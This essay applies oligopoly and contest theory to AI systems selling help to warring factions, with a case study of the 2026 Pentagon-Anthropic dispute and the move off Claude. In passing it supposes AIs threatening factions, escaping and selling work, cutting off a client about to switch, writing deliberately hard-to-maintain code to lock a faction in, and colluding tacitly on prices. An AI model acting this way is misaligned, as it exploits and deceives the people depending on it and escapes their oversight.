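### Scarcity from taking sides

An AI can have spare computing capacity and still be unavailable to one faction. Suppose X and Y could each serve both factions, but X commits to helping only A, and Y commits to helping only B. Each faction then has only one possible supplier and pays 40, the same as if each AI had capacity for only one customer.

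If X alone makes such a promise, Y can charge B 40, just as it could if A had paid X to refuse B. But Y can still offer A help at 2, so X earns nothing from A. Y profits from the shortage X created, so each AI would rather the other took sides first. X would also be tempted to break its promise, like any seller of exclusivity.

A faction should therefore work out the residual supply index for itself, leaving out every AI that won't or can't serve it, whether because of loyalty or location. Anthropic says it adds capacity in democratic countries whose laws support large-scale investment and where its hardware supply will be secure. A faction elsewhere might find that most of the world's best chips were on its rival's territory, where the rival's government could order their operators to stop serving the faction.

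## Work out the price when help is bought by the amount

So far, each faction has either had AI help or gone without it. But factions can buy much of what an AI offers in larger or smaller amounts, such as hours of computing or running copies of a model. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed this kind of market in 1838. In Cournot competition, each supplier decides how much to provide, and the price adjusts until buyers buy everything on offer.

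### Cournot's result for any number of suppliers

It is easiest to start with an ordinary market, where buyers want help for its own sake and not to defeat each other. Suppose they would pay 14 for the first unit of help and slightly less for each further one, so that

price = 14 − total amount sold

Each unit costs a supplier 2. A lone AI does best by selling 6 units at a price of 8 and earns a rent of 36.

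If two AIs shared that business, each would sell 3 units and keep 18. If X then sold a fourth unit, the price would fall to 7, but X would keep 20 while Y's rent fell to 15. Y has the same incentive, so both expand until each sells 4 units at a price of 6 and keeps 16. They stop there because a fifth unit from X would lower the price to 5 and leave X with 15.

The same reasoning works for any number of AIs. If the others sell R units between them, an AI that sells q units keeps q × (12 − R − q), which is largest when q = (12 − R) ÷ 2. With n equal AIs, R is (n − 1) × q, so each sells 12 ÷ (n + 1) units, and the price is 2 + 12 ÷ (n + 1). Their joint rent, as a share of what a lone AI would keep, is

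4n ÷ (n + 1)²

The 12 has dropped out, so these shares hold for any straight-line demand curve and any constant cost per unit.

| Number of AIs | Price per unit | Units sold | The AIs keep in total | Share of the lone AI's rent | The buyers gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 36 | 100% | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 32 | 89% | 32 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 27 | 75% | 40.5 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 9.6 | 23 | 64% | 46 |
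| 10 | 3.1 | 10.9 | 12 | 33% | 59.5 |
| Two or more, under Bertrand competition | 2 | 12 | 0 | 0% | 72 |

The second AI removes all of the rent in Bertrand's model, because X can win all of Y's business by charging slightly less than Y. It removes only a ninth of the rent in Cournot's model, where Y's 4 units will be sold whatever X does, so X can sell more only by lowering the price of everything it sells.

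### Building first and pricing later

Cournot's model doesn't explain who sets the price. *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) shows that the suppliers can set it themselves, as in Bertrand's model, and still end up with Cournot's result. In the paper's model, two firms simultaneously decide how much capacity to build. Each then sees what the other has built and sets a price.

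Suppose building a unit of capacity costs 2, using it costs nothing, and X and Y have each built 4 units. If both charge 6, buyers take all 8 units. X has no reason to charge less, since it has nothing more to sell. If X charges 7, buyers who have already bought 4 units from Y want only 3 more, so X's revenue falls from 24 to 21. The same is true for Y, so both charge 6, which is Cournot's price.

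X also has no reason to build a different amount if it expects Y to build 4:

| X builds | X's revenue | Cost of building | X keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 8 | 25 on average | 16 | 9 |

In the last row, X has enough capacity to start a price war, and prices become as unpredictable as in Edgeworth's cycle. On average, X earns only what it would get by letting Y sell out and then selling 5 units to the remaining buyers at the most profitable price, which is 5 per unit. X can foresee that its extra capacity will be wasted.

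Kreps and Scheinkman prove that Cournot's outcome is the only one possible in their model as long as capacity costs something, even if it costs very little compared with production. A market where suppliers do most of their spending after orders arrive can therefore look like Bertrand's and still have Cournot's prices. They add that it is "witless to argue in the abstract" about which model is correct, since that depends on the order in which suppliers make their decisions and what they know at the time.

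### Who gets the cheaper help

The proof depends on which buyers get the cheaper supplier's help before it runs out. Suppose the buyers are two factions, and each wants 4 units at a price of 6 or 3.5 units at a price of 7. Y charges 6, and X is considering charging 7.

- If Y sells 2 units to each faction, each will buy another 1.5 from X. X sells 3 units for 21, less than the 24 it could have had by charging 6.
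- If faction A buys all 4 of Y's units, B still needs everything. It buys 3.5 units from X for 24.5, so X gains by raising its price.

Economists call the rule in the first case efficient rationing, because the cheaper units go to the uses that buyers value most. The second case has the same effect as proportional rationing, in which every buyer has an equal chance of getting the cheaper product. Ristić and Njegovan review both rules in *Demand Rationing Rules*. They repeat the economist Jean Tirole's observation that efficient rationing would result if buyers could freely resell to each other, which factions at war would not do.

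Kreps and Scheinkman assumed efficient rationing. Davidson and Deneckere (1986) objected in *Long-Run Competition in Capacity, Short-Run Competition in Price, and the Cournot Model* that Cournot's result is unlikely without that assumption. They found that the market tends to be more competitive than Cournot's model predicts, with firms of unequal size charging different prices. According to Ristić and Njegovan, this happens because a supplier that expects its rival to raise its price will build some spare capacity, so that it can undercut the rival and take its customers.

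Ristić and Njegovan cite an experiment by Jacobs and Requate in which capacities were fixed and proportional rationing led to higher prices and profits. Buyers benefit because the prospect of those profits makes suppliers build more capacity, not because prices are lower once it exists.

Later work supports both sides. *Consumer Rationing and the Cournot Outcome* (Lepore 2011) gives a condition under which Kreps and Scheinkman's result survives proportional rationing, and Moreno and Ubeda (2006) also recover Cournot's capacities in a different model of price competition. But in *Bertrand and the long run* (Burguet and Sákovics 2016), suppliers quote each customer a personal price, which removes the need for a rationing rule. They still build too little capacity, but the outcome is more competitive than Cournot's. Two factions negotiating separately with each AI would be closest to this model,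 so the 89% for two AIs is probably too high for them even if capacity is fixed in advance.

### Computing ordered years ahead

Token prices can change overnight, but the computing that AI developers order in advance can bind them for years. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that, according to a confidential draft of the company's prospectus from September 2026, Anthropic had to pay for about 80% of its $518 billion buildout whether it used the computing or not. Its agreement with Google runs to 2033 and its agreement with Amazon to 2036, and if it spends less than it promised, it owes them the difference. Only $70.7 billion of its total commitments was due within a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

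This is the order of decisions in Kreps and Scheinkman's model. The public prospectus also let rivals see much of what Anthropic had ordered, as the model requires. In mid-2026, Anthropic's revenue was about two dollars for each dollar it spent on computing. This is compatible with Cournot competition but is weak evidence for it, because the revenue also has to cover staff and other costs, and a developer with a better AI model could charge more under Bertrand competition too.

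Two other facts fit less well. Up to $84.5 billion of the spending was for computing from Elon Musk's xAI, and Anthropic could cancel most of that with 90 days' notice. More importantly, a developer can sell capacity it had planned to use itself. In the first half of 2026, by Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. If it moved a quarter of that research computing to customers, it could roughly double what it sold them. A supplier with that much in reserve could undercut a rival and serve the customers it won, as in Bertrand's model, although it would fall behind in research if it did so for long.

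Demand is also much less certain than in the model. Suppose X and Y have each built and paid for 4 units, expecting buyers to pay up to 14.

| Most that buyers will pay for the first unit | Each AI's revenue | Each AI keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 on average | 1 |
| 14 | 24 | 16 |
| 18 | 40 | 32 |

A modest fall in demand removes nearly all of the rent, and an equal rise doubles it. If a war broke out before anyone could build more capacity, the suppliers would be in the situation shown in the last row. Kreps and Scheinkman left uncertain demand for later work, and noted that several colleagues expected it to change their result dramatically.

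### When help is only good for winning

The straight-line demand curve treats help as useful in itself. If a faction wants help only to defeat a rival, its demand curve has to be derived from the contest between them. *The theory of contests*, by Corchón, surveys the standard model, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, as in the running example, but each side can now buy as much effort as it likes.

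Suppose the factions have no strength except the help they buy, and the prize is worth 100 to each. If both pay the same price per unit, A's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. When B spends 25, A can expect the following:

| A spends | A's chance of winning | A expects after paying |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 37.5% | 22.5 |
| 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 35 | 58.3% | 23.3 |

A does best by spending 25 too. The price per unit doesn't affect this amount. If the price halves, each faction spends the same 25 on twice as much help, and neither is any more likely to win.

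The factions therefore spend 50 between them at any price. In economists' terms, their demand has an elasticity of exactly 1. (The elasticity of 1.11 that Demirer and colleagues measured is not evidence for this, because it describes customers moving between hosts.)

Now let n AIs each decide how much help to supply at a cost of 2 per unit. This combination of Tullock's contest with Cournot's suppliers is a derivation made here and not a published result. The AIs divide the 50 according to how much help each provides, so they are in a Tullock contest of their own. Menezes and Quiggin (2009), in *Markets for Influence*, describe this equivalence between a contest and a Cournot market in which buyers spend a fixed sum. In a contest among n equal sides, each spends (n − 1) ÷ n² of the prize. The AIs together therefore spend 50 × (n − 1) ÷ n on providing help, and their joint rent is

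50 ÷ n

| Number of AIs | Price per unit | Each faction buys | The AIs spend on providing help | The AIs keep in total | Each faction keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6.25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 25 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 9.4 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 11.25 | 45 | 5 | 25 |
| Two or more, under Bertrand competition | 2 | 12.5 | 50 | 0 | 25 |

The rent that the AIs lose to competition goes into chips, electricity and whatever else the extra help requires, rather than to the factions. In the running example, by contrast, the factions kept all of the 76 that a lone AI serving both of them would have lost to competition. Buyers in the ordinary market gained 54, more than the 36 the AI lost to Bertrand competition.

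The formula doesn't cover a lone AI. The factions would spend 50 on any amount of help, however small, so a lone AI would sell as little as possible and keep nearly all of the 50. It could do better by abandoning unit prices and making threats, because a faction without help would certainly lose to a rival that had some. A second AI still protects the factions from that threat, but it can't save them money by lowering the price per unit.

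The factions' spending also depends on how many there are and how evenly matched they are. Corchón's formulas imply that three equal factions would spend a total of about 67 and keep only 11 each. If there are two factions and A uses help nine times as effectively as B, each spends only 9, and A wins 90% of the time. AIs that sell by the unit therefore earn most from a close contest.

So far, each faction has decided how much to spend while taking the price as given. Menezes and Quiggin consider buyers whose purchases push the price up. In their model, two sides competing for a prize of 100 still spend 25 each if they decide how much to spend. If they decide how much influence to buy, they spend about 17 each, because each takes into account that buying more raises its own price. If they bid against each other on price, they spend 50 each, which uses up the whole prize. A government with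 a fixed budget for AI is deciding how much to spend, while two governments bidding for the last free data centre are closer to competing on price.

### When cheaper help leaves a faction better off

Diminishing returns reduce what the factions spend, but the factions still may not benefit from lower prices. In a common version of Tullock's contest, a faction's effective strength is its help raised to a power ε (epsilon) between 0 and 1, so each further unit adds less. By Corchón's formula, each faction then spends 25 × ε. If ε is 0.5, a faction has to buy four times as much help to double its strength, and it spends 12.5 and keeps 37.5. It still spends the same amount at any price, so if the price falls, it again just buys more help.

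A faction's own strength changes the result. Suppose each faction starts with strength 1, as in the running example, and each unit of help adds 1. At any price below 25, each faction buys help until its total strength is 25 ÷ price. It spends 25 − price and keeps 25 + price. Cheaper help therefore leaves each faction worse off, because both rely less on their own strength and spend more on purchases that cancel each other out. A lone AI selling by the unit at a cost of 2 would charge about 7, and each faction would keep 32. Bertrand competition would lower the price to 2 and leave each faction with 27.

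The factions benefit from a low price only if the amount of help they can use is limited. The running example has such a limit, because help can raise a faction's strength from 1 to at most 9. Those 8 units of strength cost 2 in total, or 0.25 each.

| Price per unit | Each faction buys if there is no limit | Each keeps | Each buys if 8 units is the limit | Each keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 35 | 1.5 | 35 |
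| 5 | 4 | 30 | 4 | 30 |
| 2.5 | 9 | 27.5 | 8 | 30 |
| 1 | 24 | 26 | 8 | 42 |
| 0.25 | 99 | 25.25 | 8 | 48 |

The limit starts to matter at a price of about 2.8. Above that price, lower prices harm both factions slightly, with or without a limit. Below it, factions at the limit keep everything they save, while factions without a limit keep buying. At the running example's cost, the limit is worth almost 23 to each faction.

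Whether real AI help has such a limit depends on the task. A general who already has a good campaign plan gains little from a thousand more copies of the AI that wrote it, and a faction that needs only translation or logistics will run out of work to give an AI. Such help resembles the running example, and competition between AIs would save the factions a lot. But a side can usually gain something by doing more than its opponent when it searches a rival's networks for weaknesses, designs weapons or steers drones. Two great powers buying AI research might never reach a limit.

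The factions could agree to limit how much help they buy. At a price of 2 and with no limit, each faction in the last example buys 11.5 units and keeps 27. If both agreed to buy only 2 units, each would keep 46, gaining far more than it could from any fall in the price. But a faction that secretly bought about 8 units while its rival kept to the agreement would expect to keep 59, so each would need a way to check how much AI the other was using.

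## Estimate what it costs a faction to change supplier

Bertrand competition holds X's price down to 2 because a faction can switch to Y as soon as X charges more. Switching is harder for a faction that has built its war effort around X. The faction would have to install Y, move its records and retrain its staff, and it might have to fight without AI help in the meantime. Economists use the term "switching cost" for everything a buyer loses by changing supplier.

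### What the present supplier can charge

According to *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005), a buyer faces switching costs whenever it has made an investment in one seller that it would have to repeat for another. The investment may be time spent learning to use a software package, or the trouble of setting up a bank account. Sellers can also create switching costs on purpose, as airlines do with frequent-flyer schemes.

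Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, give the basic result. If a rival would serve the buyer at cost, the present supplier can charge just under

rival's cost + buyer's switching cost

In the running example, Y would serve a faction for 2. Suppose moving to Y leaves the faction without help for a while, with a 25% chance that the decisive battle falls in that period. Going without help costs a faction 40, so the expected cost of the gap is 0.25 × 40 = 10. The migration itself costs another 3, which brings the total switching cost to 13. X can therefore charge almost 15 and keep almost 13.

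| Chance that the decisive battle falls in the gap | Switching cost | X can charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 5 |
| 10% | 7 | 9 |
| 25% | 13 | 15 |
| 50% | 23 | 25 |
| 87.5% | 38 | 40 |

The price stops rising at 40, which is what a lone AI serving both factions would charge each of them.

If both factions have a switching cost of 13, the AIs keep 26 in total, about a third of the lone AI's 76. The total is the same whether both factions depend on X or each depends on a different AI. Farrell and Klemperer's result holds for any number of identical rivals, so adding a third or a tenth AI would leave the price at 15. Who pays for the migration doesn't matter either, because if Y offered to do the work itself, it would have to add the 3 to its own price.

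War makes the present supplier's position even stronger. The gap that costs A 10 is worth 10 to B, so B would pay X up to 10 to drop A without notice. However well A negotiates, X will then refuse to serve it for less than 12, its cost of 2 plus the 10 it could get from B. B's offer gives X a small part of the lone AI's threat to side with the rival. These conclusions are inferences from the running example.

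### Bidding for the first contract

A faction that foresees this will want something in return before it becomes dependent, and the AIs have good reason to offer it. Suppose a build-up is followed by a war, and serving a faction costs an AI 2 in each stage. The AI that serves A during the build-up will keep 13 during the war, so each AI is willing to lose up to 13 to get the first contract.

In Farrell and Klemperer's model, competition makes the AIs give up the whole 13. The price in the build-up is 2 − 13 = −11, so the winner works for free and pays 11 to A. A then pays 15 in the war, so it pays 4 in total, the same as if switching were free.

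Klemperer calls this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. Banks follow it when they offer gifts to people who open an account. The AI in Shulman's scenario might be doing the same when it offers a government technology whose benefits the government can check immediately.

Klemperer thinks the bidding usually doesn't work this well, so a faction may have reason to fear depending on one AI. Switching costs raise sellers' profits in most theoretical models and in the few laboratory experiments, but Klemperer found little convincing evidence of this from real markets.

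One condition is that the supplier can hand over its later rent in advance. An escaped AI with no money can work for free during the build-up, but it can't also pay A 11. A then pays only the 15 in the war, and the AI keeps 11 after its costs of 4. If the AI can't cover its own computing, it has to charge 2 from the start, and it keeps all 13. The AI might give A extra work or technology instead of money, but only if A values it and Y can't supply it just as cheaply.

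If X and Y are identical and both look ahead, A will get its 11 even if it never thinks about the war, because the AIs will compete for the later rent anyway. A does lose something by being short-sighted when the AIs differ. Suppose that serving a faction in the war would cost Y 5 instead of 2. X, if chosen, could charge 5 + 13 = 18 in the war, while Y could charge only 2 + 13 = 15 and would keep 10 after its cost of 5. Y must also cover its cost of 2 during the build-up, so it can pay A at most 8 then.

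| | A looks ahead | A looks only at the first offer |
|---|---|---|
| X pays A in the build-up | 11 | 8 |
| X charges A in the war | 18 | 18 |
| A pays in total | 7 | 10 |
| X keeps after costs | 3 | 6 |

A short-sighted faction accepts anything slightly better than Y's 8. A faction that looks ahead knows that X will charge 3 more than Y in the war, so it demands 3 more in advance. It ends up paying 7, as it would if switching were free.

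Sometimes nobody expects the war. In peacetime, a gap in AI help decides nothing, so the switching cost is only 3. If the AIs and the faction all put the chance of war at 20%, the later rent averages 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 3 = 5, and the AIs will give the faction that much in advance. If war does come, X collects 13 after giving up 5, so it comes out 8 ahead. A faction that chose its AI for office work and later went to war would be in this position.

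A contract could fix the wartime price in advance. Farrell and Klemperer find that switching costs give suppliers no power over buyers when contracts cover all future prices and qualities. But an AI running on its own servers could break such a contract, and few contracts cover everything that will matter in a war.

### The Pentagon and Claude

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had to replace its main AI supplier in 2026. It had begun using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 the department gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

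The Pentagon therefore nominally had four suppliers. But Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, later said it had been a mistake to rely on one model alone (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs and the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence.

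Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until February 27 to accept, and Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

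President Trump and Hegseth responded the next day by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that allows the government to exclude a company from defence work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

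The department also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out the contradiction in court, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, and that Claude could fail during one because of its restrictions. Thayer (2026) takes the same view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration. Thayer argues that a company can decline the government's business, but that a supplier creates uncertainty for military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of a vital system.

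Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. It also said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Amodei had accepted the department's right to choose another contractor and offered to help with a smooth transition.

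### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one designation and the ban on contractors dealing with the company, but left the Pentagon free to change supplier.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. CCIA, a trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains the legal difference in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority thought courts should defer more to the military on national security, and it held that a company could be a supply chain risk without any hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying the law does not cover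 "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The two courts also described the restrictions differently. Lin's opinion, as Popular AI summarises it, treated them as contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means once the Pentagon had installed Claude. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Washington court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Both accounts could be true, because a model's training can make it refuse a request even if its developer can't see the request or alter the installed model.

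This difference affects the price of help as well as the lawsuit. A supplier that can stop its AI at will can leave the buyer without help at the worst moment. If the supplier has only a contract, it can complain or sue, but the buyer keeps the help while looking for a replacement.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that 17 former officials also urged the court to reconsider. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

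### How long the move took

The Pentagon needed about seven months to stop using Claude completely.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the removal order | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 0 | The department orders Claude's removal |
| June 8 | 94 | It is still testing replacements for classified systems |
| September 2 | 180 | The deadline passes |
| September 10 | 188 | Michael says about 90% of the work has moved |
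| October 5 | 213 | The BBC reports that the department has stopped using Claude |

The June entry comes from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), and the October entry from BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The move finished about a month late. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, says this was because Claude was in several systems.

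Some of the most important work moved sooner. Michael said on September 10 that Palantir's Maven work had moved "months ago", which suggests it moved by July, within about four months of the order.

To turn these times into prices, suppose that in the running example the decisive battle, if it has not already happened, has a 10% chance of happening each month. The chance that it falls within a four-month gap is then 34%, and X could charge about 19. For a seven-month gap, the chance is 52% and X could charge about 26. The 25% in the original calculation corresponds to a gap of slightly less than three months.

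But those prices assume that the old supplier stops work on the day the faction decides to leave. The Pentagon could keep using Claude while it tested and installed the replacements, so it still had a working AI for most of the seven months. A faction that can do the same pays only the 3 for migration, which limits X to a price of 5. In the running example, enough notice to cover the whole move is therefore worth 10 to a faction. A faction should ask for that notice before it signs the first contract, while the AIs are still competing.

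An AI ally may be less accommodating than Anthropic was, and stop helping as soon as it discovers that the faction is preparing to leave. A sudden stop could have been damaging for the Pentagon, which was switching suppliers during what the Washington court, in an April order, called "an active military conflict".

### What a supplier in waiting is worth

The Pentagon had signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI more than seven months before it broke with Anthropic. It did not have to find new suppliers or negotiate with them, but in June it was still testing the three companies' models for classified work. A contract with a second supplier seems to save relatively little time if nobody has installed and tested that supplier's AI.

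In the running example, a faction could keep Y installed and working alongside X, paying 3 for the installation and 2 for Y's help. Since the faction could then move to Y at no further cost, X could charge only 2. The faction would pay 7 in total instead of 15. It would also be protected if X failed or changed sides, provided Y had the capacity to take over all of X's work.

A faction might hesitate to pay for a second AI that adds nothing to its strength while the first is working. Installing Y saves A money only because it forces X to accept a lower price. If X foresaw this and offered A a price of 6, A would save 1 by not installing Y, but X could raise its price once the war began. Keeping Y running is safer unless A can hold X to its offer.

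Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models, and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Anthropic's models had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). But Michael was defending the department's policy, and Palantir sells the platform on which the change took place. Nobody has published an independent comparison of the military's work before and after the switch.

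Another official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's general AI portal, GenAI.mil, which didn't let users build agents (AIs that carry out tasks by themselves) or connect an AI to their email. Those limits would have slowed any model, so the difference in time doesn't show a large loss from changing supplier.

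### Why the case doesn't give a price

There is no sign that Anthropic tried to use the Pentagon's dependence to raise its fees. The dispute was over what the military could do with Claude. Limits on its use count as part of the price, but they brought Anthropic no money, so they were not rent in the way a payment of 13 above cost would be.

Under the switching-cost model, a buyer should tolerate limits of this kind as long as they cost it less than leaving would. The Pentagon left, so it presumably thought that leaving was worth the cost. That gives only a loose upper bound on the switching cost, because the department may have had reasons to leave besides wanting to use AI as it liked. ABC News quotes Judge Lin's finding that the government wanted to "make a public example" of Anthropic. A buyer that expects to deal with many suppliers might accept a high switching cost to leave one if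 this makes the others more cooperative.

The Pentagon also had powers that most buyers lack. It required Anthropic to keep working during the phase-out and threatened the company's business with other customers. A faction could not count on doing either to an AI that runs on its own servers. Government officials also disagreed about how to treat Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic", and that Michael insisted the next day that the company was still a supply chain risk.

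The time the move took is more useful evidence, though the Pentagon is a very large organisation with unusual security requirements. A militia with a few dozen users might switch in a week. But the Pentagon could choose among three suppliers, and a militia might find no other supplier willing to serve it.

### What makes an AI easier to replace

A common interface makes switching easier because the faction can keep its own tools when it changes AI. Sankar says people who build applications on Palantir's platform choose their models, which now include those from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He adds that the ability to choose and switch models has driven Palantir's commercial growth. This is consistent with the Maven work moving early, although other parts of the department may have been slower for reasons unrelated to their software.

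A platform can also become hard to leave. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data. A military that uses Maven for everything can change its AI quite easily but would find it much harder to leave Palantir. If leaving would cost the military 13, Palantir could take the 13 that the AI had lost to competition.

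A faction also saves time if it keeps its plans, instructions and past results in ordinary formats on its own computers, because it can give them to Y on the first day. If X holds the only copy, Y has to start from nothing, and X has good reason to delay handing over the records.

Practice with a second AI makes it cheaper for a faction to move between the two. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish the cost of learning to use a supplier, which a buyer pays once, from the cost of making a transfer, which it may pay every time it moves. Staff who have learned to use both X and Y can return to either without further training. A faction could give X most of its work and Y a small but regular share, much as many firms on Azure use several models while relying mainly on one.

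### What makes an AI harder to replace

Custom tools make it harder for a faction to switch AIs. A tool built for X may depend on exactly how X phrases its answers or handles mistakes, so a small difference in Y's behaviour can break it. The more of these tools the faction has, the more it must test before it can rely on Y.

Classified systems add to the delay because a new model needs security approval and installation on protected networks. Even on the Pentagon's general portal, ChatGPT and Grok did not join Google's Gemini until August 31, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The department had signed contracts with all three companies more than a year earlier.

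Staff habits are harder to measure. One official told Vincent that they require their team to run every product through AI at least once before submitting it, partly because using AI is "a different skill". Much of that skill would probably carry over to another model, but knowing which mistakes to watch for in a particular model would carry over less well. That knowledge matters most when staff have no time to check the model's work.

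These habits can lock a buyer in even when the technical obstacles are modest. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of federal agencies that bought mainframe computers in the 1970s. The study controlled for other reasons to prefer the previous supplier and still found that agencies tended to return to it.

A supplier can also make itself harder to replace. Klemperer cites Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other companies' blades would not fit. An AI that writes a faction's software has far more opportunity to do this. It could organise the code and records so that only it could easily maintain them, and the faction might take this for ordinary complexity. If that raised the cost of migration from 3 to 13, X could charge 25 instead of 15.

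A faction can find out how dependent it has become by handing a real task to Y for a few days in peacetime, when a failure would do little harm. The drill would measure the likely gap, reveal missing records and give the staff some practice. If it showed that Y could take over within a week, and the decisive battle had a 10% chance of happening in any month, the faction would lose only about 1 from the gap. X could then charge about 6.

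## Ask whether the AIs would undercut each other at all

If identical AIs set their prices only once, competition brings the price down to 2, because each expects to gain by taking the other's customer. But if X expects to compete with Y again next month, it has to consider how Y will respond to a price cut and may decide to leave Y's customer alone. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication.

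### How patient the AIs have to be

Suppose X and Y both charge 40 and serve one faction each, so each keeps 38 every round. If X charges slightly less in one round, it takes both factions and keeps almost 76 that round. Y then charges 2 in every later round, and neither AI earns anything again.

X therefore has to compare 76 once with 38 in every round. As before, let δ be the value an AI puts on income one round from now compared with the same income today. An endless stream of 38 is worth 38 ÷ (1 − δ), so X leaves the price alone if

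38 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 76

which requires a δ of at least 0.5.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, derive the condition for any number of equal sellers. If n AIs share the business, each earns 1/n of the total rent per round, and one that undercuts the others earns all of it once. The high price can last if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

| Number of AIs | Lowest δ that can hold the price up | The same limit as an interest rate per round |
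|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 11% |

A third AI made no difference when the AIs competed only once, but it can matter a great deal when they compete repeatedly. If δ is 0.6, two AIs can hold the price at 40, but three can't, and the price falls to 2.

The size of the rent cancels out of the condition, so AIs patient enough to hold a price of 10 could also hold a price of 40. But a price of 2 in every round is stable too, because an AI that expects its rivals to charge 2 gains nothing by asking for more. Ivaldi and colleagues say that economic theory can't predict which outcome a particular market will reach.

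### Why a war makes collusion harder

If each faction will buy help only once, X has no later income to lose by undercutting Y, and the price falls to 2.

A known end date has the same effect. Suppose everyone knows that the war will end after twelve monthly contracts. The AIs will undercut each other in the twelfth month, because no contracts follow it. They know this in the eleventh month, so they have nothing to gain by holding back then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, so they will undercut each other from the first.

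Collusion is easier if nobody knows when the war will end. Suppose the decisive battle has a 10% chance of happening each month, and the AIs are otherwise perfectly patient. With monthly contracts, δ is 0.9, since there is a 90% chance that the factions will still be buying next month. Longer contracts lower it:

| Contracts come up every | δ from one contract to the next | Most AIs that can hold the price up |
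|---|---|---|
| month | 0.90 | 10 |
| 3 months | 0.73 | 3 |
| 6 months | 0.53 | 2 |
| 12 months | 0.28 | none |

So the factions could break up a cartel of two by buying a year's help at a time. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government has bought vaccines in bulk for this reason. A single large order could also break it up. With δ at 0.9, two AIs could hold their price on an order up to nine times the usual size, but a larger one would tempt them to undercut each other.

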